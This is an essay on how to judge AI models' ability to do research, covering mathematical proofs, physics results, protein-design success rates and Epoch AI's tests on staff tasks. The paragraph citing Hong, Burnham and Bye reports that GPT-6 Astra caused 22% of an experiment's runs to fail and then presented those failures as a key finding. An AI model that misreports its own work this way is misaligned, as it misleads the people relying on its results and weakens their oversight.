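Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is a partial answer to Litt. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding to count orderings of the points and stating the right upper bound. The benchmark supplied only the conjecture, so Astra had to find that statement itself. A model that solves hard open problems must therefore sometimes discover crucial lemmas as well as prove them.

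Astra had a specific conjecture to settle, so it could tell when it had finished. Litt's search for the simplest thing that nobody understands has no such end point, and its success rate can't be calculated from a list of problems. Khaitan and colleagues let a model choose its own targets, but only from conjectures that people had already made. A fairer test of Litt's claim would be to ask models and mathematicians for new questions, hide who wrote each one, and record a few years later which ones specialists had taken up.

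### Fields without a proof checker

Most other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, and the recent successes in physics are mostly on questions that can be settled with an argument on paper. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November 2026, PSI's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speedups by its third day of work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results show that models can solve open problems outside pure mathematics, but neither comes with a count of failed attempts.

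OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*. That is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 15% if the tests were independent. The rate excludes any designs discarded before the proteins were made. Attaching to a target is also a design goal with a clear test, and a protein that attaches may still be useless as a medicine.

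The rate looks similar to some in mathematics, but failures cost more. A proof checker can reject a thousand wrong proofs for very little money. If making and testing one protein cost $1,000 (an invented figure), each success would cost about $9,200 at a rate of 35 in 322, and $100,000 at a rate of 1%. In a field where an experiment takes a year, nobody could make up for a low success rate with thousands of cheap attempts.

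Some research depends on judgement rather than on a proof or a decisive experiment. Epoch AI tests models on this kind of work by giving them tasks that its own staff do and grading the output by the standards it uses for staff work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

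One of Astra's mistakes, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), is especially relevant to experimental science. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a Lean benchmark, a mistake of this size would have made the proof fail, but Astra's report was complete and readable, and only a person who understood the experiment could tell that its main conclusion was wrong.

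*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models again fell short in November, when none of the six that Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot in how well they do research work.

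This is a small test at one organisation, whose work isn't typical of science as a whole. The test also gets harder as models improve. For example, before the October results, Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Work that fails the standard can still save time if correcting it takes less effort than starting again.

### What follows from a 10% success rate

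The table assumes that a model solved 10% of the problems it attempted from a list, that this rate includes every failure, and that someone checked the solutions.

| Inference | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| The model can solve some problems that had no known solution | Yes, if a careful search finds no earlier solutions |
| It would solve about 10% of the rest of the list under the same conditions | Yes, within the confidence interval, if the attempted problems were a random sample |
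| Its solutions advance the field | Only with evidence of their importance, such as grades fixed in advance or later work that uses them |
| Its proofs contain new ideas | Only if specialists compare them with earlier work |
| It would do as well in another area of mathematics | Only if a test in that area shows it |
| It would solve 10% of the famous problems on the list | No, because all of its successes may be on neglected ones |
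| The other 90% are beyond it | No, because a larger budget or another attempt may solve some of them |
| It can do 10% of a mathematician's job | No, because the rate doesn't measure choosing questions, explaining results or teaching |
| It would be right about 10% of open questions in biology | No, because those questions need different skills and different checks |
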